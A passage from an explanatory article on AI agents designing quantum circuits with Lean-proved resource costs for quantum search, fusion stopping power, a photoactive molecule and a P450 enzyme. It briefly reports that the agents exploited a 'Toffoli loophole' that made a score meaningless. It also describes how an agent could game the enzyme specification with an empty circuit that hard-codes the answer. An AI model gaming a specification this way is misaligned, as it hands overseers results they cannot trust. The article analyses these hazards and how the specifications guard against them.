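Circuits based on this walk produced the largest savings for find-all, up to 2.57×. Across all settings, R ranges from 0.024 to 0.818. The low values are partly due to the reference scale, which adds up k separate searches. For k = 1,024, D is as long as about 63 single-item searches, so R is far below 1 for a circuit that collects many items at once.

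### Old ideas and new ones

Shirobokov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of improvement. A recombination connects published subroutines with new ordinary control logic and leaves the subroutines unchanged. A new coherent mechanism changes the quantum operations or measurements within the search. They list seven examples:

| Mechanism | Kind | Task | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-loop pipelining | Recombination | Find-all, k similar to m or larger | Each register runs a weakly measured loop on the whole list. After a success, only that register restarts. |
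| Sibling sub-block re-search | Recombination | Find-all, k near √m | All registers search again in the blocks where an item has already turned up. |
| Re-partitioned sweeps | Recombination | Find-all, k below m | The program repeats short searches with new blocks each time, and a weakly measured loop finds the last item. |
| Odd-parity reflection | New | Find-any | The registers search jointly for a group with an odd number of marked items. |
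| Tensor-power conveyor | New | Find-all, k much larger than m | A free rotation repeatedly moves the amplitude of found items into storage registers. |
| Johnson-graph walk | New | Find-all, m at least 4 | Amplitude moves between sets of m items. |
| Slice zoom | New | Find-all, k at most 8 | The program narrows the search to slices of the list, so later rounds have fewer items to search. |

The second entry is a recombination that achieves a lot with simple reasoning. With 32 marked items and 1,024 blocks, the chance that at least two items share a block is about 38%. When they do, a search designed for one item per block finds one and misses the other. A missing item is therefore most likely to be in a block where the program has already found one.

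The mechanisms interact, so Shirobokov and colleagues give only the combined saving for each setting. Their results don't show how much of the 2.57× would remain if the agents had used only recombinations.

The baselines make this harder to judge. Except where k = 1, each baseline comes from a single earlier paper, so combining two known methods counts as progress. For find-all with one register and several marked items, for example, the baseline repeats the early-stopped search, which gives 0.879. Replacing that search with Fang and Heunen's loop gives 0.818, a 1.07× improvement that needs no new idea. Shirobokov and colleagues made this replacement in the baseline for one marked item but not here.

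For find-all with m and k both at least 2, Shirobokov and colleagues had to build the baseline themselves. Grover and Radhakrishnan's 2004 paper gave the cost only up to an unspecified constant factor, and it required a correct answer with probability at least ¾ instead of certainty. Shirobokov and colleagues turned the 2004 method into a definite program with two passes. The first counts down from whichever starting number gives the lowest cost. The second uses the known value of k to work out how many items are missing and counts down from there. This is a reasonable reading of the 2004 method, but the 2.57× saving depends on it, and a better second pass in the baseline could reduce that saving.

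### What the score leaves out

The score assumes that the oracle takes nearly all of the running time. This is plausible when checking an item requires a long calculation. If the check is quick, the operation on the Johnson graph could take longer than the queries it saves. The score also sets no limit on the number of qubits, even though a machine that makes 1,024 queries at once needs 1,024 copies of the oracle circuit. These results therefore can't be compared with the spacetime savings in the other four problems.

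The circuits also rely on knowing k, the number of marked items. When k is unknown, the best schedule Fang and Heunen analysed takes about 1.28 times as many queries as standard Grover search with k known.

When m and k are fixed, every quantum search of a list of length N needs a number of rounds proportional to √N, and the agents reduced only the constant factor. Cutting the rounds by a factor of 2.57 lets a program search a list about 6.6 times as long in the same number of rounds. The Lean theorems give upper bounds, so a smaller constant may be possible.

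## Fusion fuel: proving a simulation only for physically possible states

The search theorems hold for every possible set of marked items. The fusion theorem deliberately covers only states that electrons can physically be in, which are a tiny fraction of the states the qubits can represent. The agents' largest saving depends on this restriction.

### Stopping power

In inertial-confinement fusion, lasers or other drivers compress a small target of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei begin to fuse. The reactions release fast helium nuclei, called alpha particles. The fuel ignites only if these particles deposit enough energy in it to keep the reaction going. Target designers therefore need to know the fuel's stopping power, the rate at which it absorbs kinetic energy from a charged particle passing through.

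Physicists have tables of measured stopping powers for ordinary materials, but not for fuel on its way to ignition. In *Quantum computation of stopping power for inertial fusion target design*, Rubin, Berry and colleagues (2023) explained that laboratories can produce matter this hot and dense only briefly and unevenly. The most detailed calculations on ordinary computers follow every electron, but treat each one as responding only to the average effect of the others. Even these calculations take hundreds of millions of processor hours a year, and the approximation is notoriously difficult to improve step by step.

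Rubin and colleagues proposed using a quantum computer instead:

1. Prepare the electrons in a random state typical of the fuel's temperature, and send in an alpha particle at a chosen velocity.
2. Simulate the motion of the electrons and the alpha particle for a time t.
3. Measure the alpha particle's momentum, which gives its kinetic energy.
4. Repeat for several values of t. The stopping power is the average energy lost per unit of distance.

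In Google's version, t ranges from 1 to 10 atomic units, with 50 runs for each value and 500 in total. An atomic unit of time is about 24 attoseconds (billionths of a billionth of a second). The agents had to design the circuit for the second step.

### The particles and their energy

The model is a cube about 0.7 nanometres wide that repeats in every direction. It contains 216 protons, 218 electrons and one alpha particle. The two extra electrons balance the alpha particle's double charge. The protons stay fixed, which Rubin and colleagues consider justified because the fuel's nuclei move much more slowly than the alpha particle.

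The qubits store the momentum of each moving particle. An electron's momentum has three components, each a whole number from −31 to 31 stored in six qubits, one for the sign and five for the size. The alpha particle's components range from −127 to 127 and take eight qubits each. The 218 electrons and the alpha particle together take 218 × 18 + 24 = 3,948 qubits, before any ancillas.

Conventional simulations usually move the alpha particle through the fuel at a fixed velocity, so the forces on the electrons change with time. Rubin and colleagues made the alpha particle part of the quantum system and let it slow down. The equations of motion then stay the same throughout the simulation, which allows a simpler algorithm.

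This is also why the alpha particle needs wider registers. It starts as a wave packet, a superposition of nearby momenta. If the range of momenta is too narrow, the particle's charge spreads over too much space and no longer acts like a nucleus. In tests with a proton as the moving particle, Rubin and colleagues found that a momentum spread of 4 atomic units needed seven qubits per component and a spread of 10 needed nine. They recommended a spread between 5 and 10. Google's eight qubits are consistent with that recommendation, but Lean can't check whether eight is enough.

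The Hamiltonian, H, is the energy function of the whole system. It adds up the kinetic energy of the electrons and the alpha particle, and the potential energy from the attraction between electrons and protons, the repulsion between electrons, and the forces between the alpha particle and everything else. H also determines how the system changes. After a time t, a state |ψ⟩ becomes e⁻ⁱᴴᵗ|ψ⟩. If the state has a definite energy E, only its phase changes, by an angle Et. Any other state is a superposition of states with different energies. Their phases change at different rates, which alters how the states interfere and makes the particles move.

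### Simulating motion with walk steps

A quantum computer cannot apply H directly because H is not unitary. The standard solution is to write H as a weighted sum of unitary operations. The sum of the absolute values of the weights is called λ.

Take a single qubit with energy 5 in the state |0⟩ and energy 1 in the state |1⟩. Its Hamiltonian is 3I + 2Z, where I does nothing and the Z gate reverses the sign of |1⟩, so λ = 5. A circuit can encode this Hamiltonian with one extra qubit, the index:

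1. Put the index into the state √0.6|0⟩ + √0.4|1⟩. The squared amplitudes are the weights 3 and 2 divided by λ.
2. Apply I to the system where the index is 0, and Z where it is 1.
3. Undo the first step.

The amplitude for finding the index back at 0 is now 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 if the system is in |0⟩, and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if it is in |1⟩. These are the two energies divided by λ. The fourth and final operation of the walk step reverses the sign of every branch in which the index is not 0. For a state with energy E, the whole step acts as a rotation by an angle whose cosine is E/λ. The angle is 0 degrees for |0⟩ and about 78.5 degrees for |1⟩.

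To turn this angle into the phase Et that the simulation needs, quantum signal processing inserts an adjustable one-qubit rotation between successive walk steps. With d walk steps, the circuit can multiply each state by a polynomial of degree d in E/λ. The right rotations make this polynomial very close to e⁻ⁱᴱᵗ.

The number of steps depends on λt because of how quickly this function oscillates. Let x = E/λ, which lies between −1 and 1. The real part of e⁻ⁱᴱᵗ is cos(λt·x), and it crosses zero about 2λt/π times in that range. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so a larger λt requires a polynomial of higher degree and therefore more walk steps. Shirobokov and colleagues used this formula for the earlier design:

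steps = λt + 1.04 × (λt)^(1/3) × (log₂(1/ε))^(2/3),

where ε is the permitted error. For the earlier design, λ is 1,744,784 hartree (the atomic unit of energy, about 27 electronvolts). With t = 1 and ε = 0.01, the first term is about 1.74 million steps and the second is only about 440. Higher accuracy thus adds very few steps. To make the simulation much shorter, a designer has to reduce λ.

### Reading the specification

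Shirobokov and colleagues printed an abridged version of the Lean specification. It has four main parts around the five gaps for the agents to fill.

The specification first defines what the system qubits represent. They store the momentum of every moving particle, as described above. The specification excludes the one pattern in each register that would stand for "minus zero", so every number has a single representation.

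Next comes the condition on accuracy. There has to be a unitary operation W on the system and ancilla qubits that satisfies

‖W(|ψ⟩|0…0⟩) − eⁱᵠ(e⁻ⁱᴴᵗ|ψ⟩)|0…0⟩‖ ≤ 10⁻².

The first term is the state that W produces when the ancillas start at 0, and the second is the state that the true evolution would produce, with the ancillas still at 0. The factor eⁱᵠ allows a common phase. The double bars stand for the distance between the two states, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their amplitudes. If this distance is at most 0.01, the probability of any measurement result is wrong by at most one percentage point. Anything left in the ancillas adds to the distance, so the limit covers both simulation errors and dirty ancillas.

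The condition has to hold for:

- every arrangement of the 216 protons
- every initial momentum of the alpha particle up to a velocity of about 4 atomic units
- every whole number t from 1 to 10
- every way of dividing the electrons into spin-up and spin-down
- every state |ψ⟩ that is antisymmetric, meaning that its amplitudes change sign when two electrons with the same spin trade places

Proton positions are real numbers, so the proof has to treat them as symbols to cover the infinitely many possible arrangements. The division into spins is on the list because the qubits don't store spin. H doesn't depend on spin and cannot change it, so each electron keeps the spin it started with.

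The third part of the specification requires the compiled program to act as W whenever the ancillas start at 0. The program can measure ancillas and choose later gates based on the results, but every sequence of results must lead to the same W. W is a mathematical object, so without this requirement an agent could prove that a good W exists and submit an unrelated circuit.

The last part defines the cost as 50 repeats × 10 times × Q·T, and the proved total for these 500 runs is 229,357,900,876,653,900. Shirobokov and colleagues divided it by 500 to report the average cost per run, because a quantum computer has to keep its qubits coherent for only one run at a time.

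### Why at most two electrons share a point

The restriction to antisymmetric states comes from physics. Electrons with the same spin are identical, and the amplitude of any arrangement changes sign when two of them trade places. If both are at the same point, trading places changes nothing, so the amplitude equals its own negative and must be 0. Two electrons with the same spin are therefore never at the same point, which is a form of the Pauli exclusion principle. Since there are only two spins, a point can hold at most two electrons.

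The registers can also represent states that break this rule, such as 218 electrons at the same point, and a conventional design has to set λ high enough for those states too. In the earlier circuit, each electron-proton pair and each electron-electron pair adds 22.53 hartree to λ, regardless of how far apart the two particles are. The 47,088 electron-proton pairs and 23,653 electron-electron pairs together account for 91% of λ.

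The agents' circuit uses a quantum Fourier transform to convert the electrons' momenta into positions on a grid, applies the forces there and converts back. Positions are convenient because the energy of two charges depends only on the distance between them. Using positions halves each pair's contribution to λ, to 11.3 hartree, but Shirobokov and colleagues note that the extra gates in each walk step cancel this gain. The main advantage is that positions let the circuit use the exclusion principle.

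Suppose an electron at a grid point close to a proton has potential energy v. (Here v is negative, but only its size matters for λ.) If n electrons are at the point, their energy is vn. A circuit that adds up the electrons one by one has to allow for all 218 of them, so this point adds 218 times the size of v to λ.

The agents' circuit counts the electrons with phases instead. In one branch of a superposition, each electron at the point multiplies the amplitude by i. In another, each electron multiplies it by −i. When the branches interfere, the result is the average of iⁿ and (−i)ⁿ, which is cos(πn/2):

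| Electrons at the point, n | cos(πn/2), which the circuit computes | 1 − n, which gives the correct energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 |

The two columns agree for 0, 1 and 2 electrons. The energy vn equals v − v(1 − n), so the circuit can use −v·cos(πn/2) in place of vn. Omitting the constant v changes only the common phase, which the theorem allows. Because the cosine's absolute value is at most 1, the point adds |v| to λ once instead of 218 times.

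The circuit is wrong for three or more electrons at the same point, because it treats three as one and four as none. If the specification had required the right evolution for every qubit state, as the specification for the light-sensitive molecule does, no agent could have proved this circuit correct.

The agents also proved the exclusion principle instead of assuming it. The specification requires only that the input be antisymmetric in terms of momenta, and the agents' solution includes a proof that such a state never has more than two electrons at a grid point. This follows because the Fourier transform acts the same way on every electron, so swapping two of them still reverses the sign after the change from momenta to positions.

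The theorem also covers the whole run, not just one walk step. A circuit that gave the right energy at first but gradually moved the electrons into impossible states would not satisfy it. The exact evolution cannot move them into such states, because H treats all electrons alike and therefore keeps an antisymmetric state antisymmetric.

In a way, the agents repeated what they did with the Toffoli loophole, finding something the specification did not require and leaving it out. That loophole made the score meaningless, but this omission does not, because simulating real fuel never requires the right answer for three electrons at one point.

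A correct circuit could fail the usual test, which starts with single strings of 0s and 1s. Each string assigns a definite momentum to each numbered electron, so it is not antisymmetric. A permitted input must combine the strings for every way of exchanging electrons of the same spin, each with the correct sign. With 109 electrons of each spin, all with different momenta, that is about 10³⁵² strings.

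### Near and distant electrons

The phase-counting subroutine must check every electron against every grid point near a given proton or electron. This uses many gates, so it is worthwhile only where the forces are strong. The agents therefore split the potential in two at 1.4 hartree, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.6 Bohr radii, or 0.03 nanometres.

The subroutine handles the part above 1.4 hartree. The circuit still sums the rest pair by pair, but each pair now contributes 0.74 hartree to λ, about 30 times less than in the earlier design. The 70,741 pairs together contribute about 52,000 hartree instead of 1.59 million. With the short-range part, the kinetic energy and the alpha particle's interactions included, the new λ is 135,600 hartree.

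Protons caused another problem because they usually lie between grid points. The circuit shifts all the electrons until the proton lines up with a grid point, applies the proton's force, and then shifts the electrons back. When the qubits store momenta, each shift only changes the phase, by an amount that depends on the electrons' total momentum.

This total is the sum of 218 momenta. Earlier versions of the circuit calculated it four times in every walk step, which took about a fifth of the T gates. The final circuit keeps the total in a register from one walk step to the next. Each of its three components can be as large as 218 × 31 = 6,758, which takes 13 qubits plus one for the sign, so the register has 42 qubits. Forces between electrons leave the total unchanged, but the protons and the alpha particle can change it. The circuit therefore clears the register before it applies the forces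 and computes the total again afterwards. Keeping the total between steps halves the number of additions and reduces the T gates per walk step by 10%.

### The saving and its baseline

These are the figures for an average run:

| | Earlier design | Agents' circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ, in hartree | 1,744,784 | 135,600 | 12.9× lower |
| Walk steps | 9.60 million | 747,000 | 12.8× fewer |
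| T gates per walk step | 99,920 | about 141,500 | 1.42× more |
| T gates | 959 billion | 106 billion | 9.1× fewer |
| Logical qubits | 5,650 | 4,338 | 1.30× fewer |
| Spacetime cost | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8× lower |

The 11× in Shirobokov and colleagues' earlier abstract belongs to a slightly larger circuit with 4,374 qubits.

Almost all of the saving comes from the shorter walk, which has so many fewer steps that the extra computation in each one hardly matters. The reduction in qubits comes entirely from the ancillas, whose number fell from 1,702 to 390. Of the remaining ancillas, 213 form a workspace that all the subroutines borrow and return clean. Three teams shrank this workspace from 288 qubits to 231 over five successive records. Removing every remaining ancilla would reduce the qubit count by only another 9%, because the specification fixes the number of system qubits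 at 3,948.

The baseline comes from the 2024 journal version of Rubin and colleagues' paper. Shirobokov and colleagues took the number of qubits, the 24,980 Toffoli gates per walk step, and λ from its tables, and multiplied the number of Toffoli gates by four to get the number of T gates. They used the formula above to calculate the number of steps for each t and took the average.

Several of these choices keep the baseline low. The formula in the 2023 preprint gives twice as many steps, so using it would have doubled the saving. Rubin and colleagues also counted only the leading contributions to the number of Toffoli gates, while the Lean count includes every T gate in the new circuit, including the 59,600 that prepare its registers at the start of a run. The 2024 paper also gave an estimate for a different simulation method, which needs 11.7 times as many Toffoli gates. However, Shirobokov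 and colleagues did not look for later improvements to the walk step to add to the baseline, although they did look for later improvements for the enzyme. The 11.8× is therefore a saving over one published design, and experts might have closed part of the gap with methods already in the literature.

### Before and after the simulation

The resource estimate excludes initial state preparation and the final measurement. The measurement is simple because the alpha particle's 24 qubits already encode its momentum.

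Preparation takes more work. Rubin and colleagues start each run from a Slater determinant, an antisymmetric combination of one-electron states, which they choose at random according to the fuel's temperature. The number of gates grows roughly with the number of electrons times the number of momenta each can have, which is 218 × 250,047, or about 55 million, for Google's model. The simulation uses 106 billion T gates, so preparation would remain a small part of the total unless the factors missing from this rough estimate multiply it by hundreds. Reducing the simulation's gate count by a factor of 11.8 makes any such omission 11.8 times as large relative to the simulation.

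The initial state is also an approximation. An exact thermal state of interacting electrons is probably too hard to prepare, even on a quantum computer, so Rubin and colleagues use a thermal state from a mean-field calculation instead. The Lean theorem does not cover how good this approximation is.

The guarantee does, however, depend on the preparation in one respect, because it applies only to antisymmetric inputs. A Slater determinant is antisymmetric by construction, but a real preparation circuit would have small errors. These errors cannot grow during the simulation. If the part of the initial state that is not antisymmetric has an amplitude of δ, it can add at most 2δ to the final error, whatever the circuit does to it. For example, an amplitude of 0.001 would raise the error limit from 0.01 to 0.012.

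## A light-driven molecule: proving that a circuit exists without writing out every gate

The circuit for the light-sensitive molecule has to be right for every state its qubits can hold, while the fusion circuit has to be right only for antisymmetric states. Unlike in an ordinary circuit design, nobody has worked out what 3.3 million of the molecule circuit's rotations are. The agents proved only that they exist.

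### Why the nuclei cannot stay fixed

The molecule, C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, has 47 nuclei and 187 electrons. *Efficient Simulation of Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (Pocrnic, Loaiza and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a test case because chemists have proposed similar molecules for harvesting sunlight. When such a molecule absorbs light, the transfer of an electron is coupled to the transfer of two protons.

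Chemists usually simplify such problems with the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. Nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons, so the calculation treats them as fixed, finds the energy of the electrons, and repeats this for other positions of the nuclei. The nuclei then move on the resulting energy surface. After a molecule absorbs light, however, several electronic states can have similar energies, and the motion of the nuclei can carry the molecule from one state to another, which a single energy surface can't describe. Protons are also light enough to tunnel through energy barriers, and a calculation misses this if it treats them as classical particles.

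An exact calculation on an ordinary computer gets exponentially harder as the number of particles grows. A quantum computer can store the nuclei in the same way as the electrons. Kassal (2008) found in *Polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the simulation of chemical dynamics* that this is more efficient than the Born–Oppenheimer approximation for reactions with more than about four atoms.

Google's specification describes the position of each of the 234 particles with three coordinates of eight qubits each, for a total of 5,616 qubits. The particles move in a box 44 ångströms (4.4 nanometres) wide, and the circuit has to simulate one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. That is much too short for a whole reaction. Even a hydrogen molecule, which vibrates very fast, takes about eight femtoseconds to vibrate once. One femtosecond serves as a unit for comparing designs, because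 the number of gates grows in proportion to the simulated time.

The energy of two charges is proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them, so it would be infinite if they were at the same point. The specification therefore stops the energy from growing below a certain distance. This limit is one grid step (0.17 ångströms) if either particle is an electron, and 0.49 ångströms for two nuclei, which is less than the length of the shortest chemical bond (0.74 ångströms, in the hydrogen molecule). The Lean proof shows that the circuit simulates this modified model, but it doesn't cover the claim that real nuclei almost never come closer than the limit, which Pocrnic and colleagues support with a statistical argument.

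### What it costs to cover every state

Shirobokov and colleagues required the circuit to be correct on every state because the earlier design is. This requirement ruled out the phase-counting method that saved the most in the fusion problem.

The requirement also sets a minimum for λ, and therefore for the number of walk steps. E/λ is a cosine, so λ must be at least |E| for every energy E the qubits can represent. A circuit can lower this minimum by first subtracting a constant from all energies, but never below half the difference between the highest and lowest.

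In this model, the extreme energies belong to states that no molecule could be in. The potential energy is about 71,000 hartree if all the electrons are at one point and all the nuclei are at another in the opposite corner of the box, and about −36,000 hartree if all 234 particles are at the same point. To be correct for both states, a walk step of this kind needs a λ of at least half the difference, or about 53,500 hartree. The real molecule's energy is only about −1,100 hartree. The agents reached a λ of 80,450 hartree, so a better design could shorten the walk by at most a third unless people relaxed the specification. Shirobokov and colleagues give the requirement to be correct for such impossible states as an example of how a specification limits what agents can achieve.

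The specification is also stricter about ancillas than the earlier design. As in the fusion problem, anything left in the ancillas counts towards the error limit of 0.01. Pocrnic and colleagues applied the same limit only to the part of the output in which the ancillas have returned to 0.

The part they left out can be large. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to 1, so if the first has length 1 − δ, the other has length √(1 − (1 − δ)²), or about √(2δ). In the earlier design, the polynomial that approximates the evolution may be wrong by up to 0.00077, and a δ of that size means the omitted part can have a length of about 0.039. The total error is then only guaranteed to be below √(0.01² + 0.039²) ≈ 0.041, about four times Google's limit.

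The actual error could be smaller, and meeting the stricter limit would add relatively few gates to the earlier design. Pocrnic and colleagues calculated that making the permitted error a billion times smaller would increase the number of Toffoli gates for this molecule by only about half.

### Three cheaper parts of the walk step

The agents cut the number of T gates per walk step to about a third, almost entirely through three changes:

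| Part of a walk step | T gates, earlier design | T gates, agents' circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing two particles' coordinates together | 46,800 | 25,102 |
| Preparing the weights | 22,500 | 1,256 |
| Computing 1/r | 19,800 | 3,060 |
| Kinetic energy and reflection | under 1,000 | 698 |
| Rotation after the step | not counted | 76 |
| Total | about 90,000 | 30,192 |

A walk step handles all pairs of particles in superposition, but the circuit for the force between two particles acts on fixed qubits. The earlier design therefore swaps the chosen pair's coordinates into those qubits and later swaps them back, which takes as many gates as swapping them in. The agents' circuit instead copies the coordinates into ancillas and leaves the originals in place, so it can erase the copies by measuring them and then applying Clifford corrections. Copying takes 24,194 T gates, and erasing takes only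 908. This change produced the 34% improvement that began at a conference.

r² is easy to calculate from the coordinates, but 1/r is harder. The earlier design puts a register into a superposition of whole numbers m from 0 to M − 1. It gives the sign +1 to branches where m²r² is less than M², and alternating signs to the rest. The alternating signs cancel, so the average over all branches is close to 1/r. But testing the condition requires multiplying m² by r², which uses many T gates.

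The agents' circuit divides the range of r² into intervals and approximates 1/r on each with a cubic polynomial in Bernstein form:

(1 − x)³w₀ + 3x(1 − x)²w₁ + 3x²(1 − x)w₂ + x³w₃,

where x is the position within the interval, from 0 to 1. The circuit never calculates these powers. It compares x with three registers, each in an equal superposition of numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many are smaller than x. The chance that exactly k are smaller is the factor in front of wₖ, so looking up wₖ gives the polynomial on average.

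For example, the interval from r² = 4 to r² = 8 has coefficients 0.5, 0.417, 0.383 and 0.354. At r² = 6, x is ½, and the chances of counting 0, 1, 2 or 3 smaller numbers are ⅛, ⅜, ⅜ and ⅛. The weighted average of the coefficients is 0.407, while 1/√6 is 0.408. Narrower intervals make the approximation more accurate, and the agents' circuit uses a table of 512 coefficients.

A carbon nucleus attracts an electron six times as strongly as a hydrogen nucleus, so it needs six times the weight. The earlier design prepares these unequal weights with a lookup table and several more steps. The agents' circuit starts with an equal superposition and uses Boolean logic to assign one branch to each hydrogen nucleus, six to each carbon, seven to each nitrogen and eight to the oxygen. Each branch then applies the force of one unit of charge. The circuit handles the other weights in a similar way.

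Each of these ideas has some precedent. Shirobokov and colleagues point to earlier designs that copied the bits of a particle's momentum or assigned branches by charge, and to earlier work on sampling Bernstein polynomials. The agents combined these methods and proved that the resulting circuit stays within the error limit.

### Rotations that nobody has calculated

The circuit repeats the same walk step 3,326,847 times, so a Lean file has to describe that step only once. The circuit also has 3,326,848 one-qubit rotations, which set the polynomial and differ from each other.

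The proof shows that suitable rotations exist for a polynomial close enough to the true evolution, but the agents did not calculate those rotations. Mathematicians often prove that something exists without calculating it. For example, x⁵ + x rises continuously from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, so the equation x⁵ + x = 1 must have a solution somewhere in between.

The machine cannot perform arbitrary rotations directly, so it approximates each one with a sequence of Clifford and T gates. The agents also proved that these sequences exist, by adapting a technique in which a program chooses at random between slightly inaccurate sequences so that the errors partly cancel. The specification requires a single fixed operation W, so the proof shows that a fixed choice from a finite table is accurate enough.

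The axiom Classical.choice allows a Lean definition to use an object that is known to exist, even if nobody has constructed it. Nobody can yet print out the full circuit, but Lean can still count its T gates exactly because the proof establishes how many T gates the sequences contain, as well as how accurate the sequences are. The arcsin circuit, by comparison, is an explicit list of gates.

Before anyone could run the molecule's circuit, they would have to calculate all 3,326,848 rotations and find a gate sequence for each. Known algorithms can calculate the rotations in time polynomial in the number of steps, but nobody has done it at this size.

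The calculated rotations would also contain rounding errors, which the existing theorem does not cover. Errors in successive operations at most add up, so if each rotation were off by 10⁻¹², the total error would grow by no more than about 0.0000033. Someone would still have to check that the rotations were that accurate and that the gate sequences matched them. Otherwise, a mistake in the program that generated the rotations could produce a wrong circuit even though the Lean theorem is true.

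The earlier design relies on the same kind of rotations, and nobody has calculated those either. Its polynomial has a higher degree, so the calculation would take longer. Pocrnic and colleagues also treated the gates for the rotations as negligible and left them out of their estimate. These gates make up about 0.25% of the T gates in the agents' circuit, so the omission hardly affects the comparison.

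### The count and the baseline

The total number of T gates is

3,326,847 × 30,192 + 60,264 + 245 = 100,444,225,133.

The first term covers the walk steps and rotations, the second covers two slightly longer steps at the ends of the circuit, and the third is a one-time overhead. The circuit uses 5,616 qubits for the particles and 417 ancillas, for a total of 6,033 qubits. Its spacetime cost is therefore about 6.06 × 10¹⁴.

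Pocrnic and colleagues estimated 273 billion Toffoli gates and 6,198 qubits, for a cost of 6.77 × 10¹⁵. Shirobokov and colleagues first improved this baseline with a result from August 2026. *Improved constant factors for qubitized Hamiltonian simulation* (Pocrnic and Motlagh, 2026) shows that the usual formula overestimates the number of walk steps. The polynomial comes from an infinite series whose terms shrink very quickly after the first λt or so, where t is the simulated time. The older formula kept about 1.36λt terms, but the new proof shows that only slightly more than λt are needed. This lowers the baseline from 12.1 million walk steps to 8.9 million and its cost to 4.98 × 10¹⁵. The cost of the agents' circuit is 8.22 times lower than this improved baseline and about 11 times lower than the original estimate.

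The saving comes mainly from the agents' circuit using 2.98 times fewer T gates per walk step and taking 2.68 times fewer steps. It takes fewer steps because λ fell from 216,000 to 80,450 hartree.

Much of this drop in λ, however, seems to come from an error in the baseline. Pocrnic and colleagues' formula for λ uses atomic units, so the width of the box should be 83.15 Bohr radii, or 44 ångströms. With that width, the formula gives about 103,000 hartree. It gives the published 216,000 only if 44 is used without conversion. Using the unconverted width also reproduces the published λ for each of the other four reactions in their paper, so a missed unit conversion is the likely explanation.

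Shirobokov and colleagues used the published λ for the baseline but calculated the λ of the agents' circuit with the correct width. With the correct width, the baseline would need about 4.2 million walk steps instead of 8.9 million, and the saving would be about 3.9×. The discrepancy affects only the baseline, which Lean did not check, so the proved resource count for the agents' circuit would not change.

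## A drug-metabolising enzyme: a specification that an empty circuit cannot satisfy

The fusion and molecule circuits have to reproduce how particles move, but the enzyme circuit has to output a number, the energy of a molecule. This makes its specification easier to cheat, because an agent could build the right number into its submission and leave the circuit empty.

### The enzyme and its spin states

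Cytochrome P450 enzymes break down most human medicines. Knowing how these enzymes react with a new drug helps chemists predict how quickly the body will clear it and whether the reaction will produce toxic by-products. The reaction takes place at the enzyme's heme group, a flat ring of atoms around an iron atom. The enzyme briefly takes a form called Compound I, in which the iron is bound to an oxygen atom on one side of the ring and to one of the protein's cysteines on the other.

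How Compound I reacts depends on the spins of its electrons. Its doublet, quartet and sextet states, with total spins of ½, 3/2 and 5/2, have almost the same energy. According to Shirobokov and colleagues, approximate methods on ordinary computers disagree about the order of these energies. The usual target, "chemical accuracy", is an error of at most 1.6 millihartree (thousandths of a hartree). The total energy in Google's model is about −130 hartree, so the error can be at most about one part in 80,000.

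The model has 63 electrons in 58 orbitals. Each orbital can hold one electron of each spin, which gives 116 places, and one qubit per place records whether it is occupied. No place can hold two electrons, so the exclusion principle that the fusion agents had to prove is built into this encoding. The 63 electrons can occupy the 116 places in about 4 × 10³³ ways.

### How phase estimation measures an energy

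The circuit uses walk steps, as in the fusion simulation, and each step changes the phase of a state by an angle φ that depends on its energy. Phase estimation measures that angle:

1. A register of extra qubits starts in a superposition of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. In the branch with the number k, the circuit applies k walk steps, so the phase changes by kφ.
3. The phases now form a regular pattern across the register. A quantum Fourier transform, run backwards, converts the pattern into a number y that the circuit can measure.
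4. An ordinary formula, the decoder, converts y into an energy.

Two states with similar energies have similar angles, and telling them apart takes many steps. The number of steps is about πλ/(2ε), where ε is the permitted error and λ is the sum of the weights in the Hamiltonian. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of steps, whereas in the fusion circuit a smaller error added very few.

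Low, King and colleagues (2025), in *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification*, found a way to shorten the walk. They wrote the Hamiltonian as a constant plus a sum of squares. Squares are never negative, so the constant, E_min, is a lower bound on every energy. The angle then satisfies

E = E_min + Λ(1 + cos φ),

where Λ plays the part of λ. Low energies correspond to angles close to 180 degrees, where the cosine is almost flat and a small change in energy therefore makes a large change in the angle. The number of steps depends on Λ sin φ instead of Λ. For the enzyme, Λ is about 97 hartree, but the lowest energy is only about 5 hartree above E_min, so Λ sin φ is about 30. The walk is about a third as long.

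### The empty circuit

The specification gives the decoder a fixed form:

energy estimate = c + s·|cos(πy/2ᵇ)|.

The agent chooses the numbers b, c and s along with the circuit. This form suits both ordinary phase estimation and the sum-of-squares version.

Suppose the specification had asked only for the lowest energy, E₀, to within 1 millihartree. An agent could then submit a circuit with no gates and set s = 0 and c = E₀. The decoder would return E₀ whatever the measurement result. The circuit's spacetime cost would be 0, and Lean would accept the proof because every statement in it would be true.

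The agent might not need to know E₀. Lean can define objects that nobody has calculated, as with the rotations in the molecule circuit. Unless the specification required an explicit value for c, the agent could define c as "the lowest energy of this Hamiltonian".

Shirobokov and colleagues prevented this by requiring one circuit and one decoder to work for every 63-electron state of definite energy up to E₀ + Δ, where Δ is 0.1 hartree. For a state with energy E, the results must satisfy

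Σ p(y) × (min(estimate, E₀ + Δ) − min(E, E₀ + Δ))² ≤ ε²,

where p(y) is the probability of measuring y and ε is 1 millihartree. Inside the window, this limits the root-mean-square error to ε, with any estimate above the window counted as its upper edge. The circuit does not have to find the energy of a state above the window, but its estimates must not fall more than ε below the upper edge, again in root mean square.

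It takes only a few lines to show that a circuit that ignores its input cannot meet this condition:

1. Such a circuit has the same probabilities p(y) for every state. Let m be the average of its estimates, with those above the window counted as E₀ + Δ.
2. An average error is never larger than the root-mean-square error. For the lowest state, m must therefore be within ε of E₀.
3. For any state above the window, m must be within ε of E₀ + Δ.
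4. Both can be true only if Δ ≤ 2ε, which is 2 millihartree.

The window is 100 millihartree wide, 50 times too wide for an empty circuit to satisfy the specification. The argument also rules out random guessing, because it holds for any probabilities p(y). An agent also couldn't satisfy the specification by measuring only the total spin and looking up the stored energy for that spin, because many states far above the window have the same spins as the low-energy ones.

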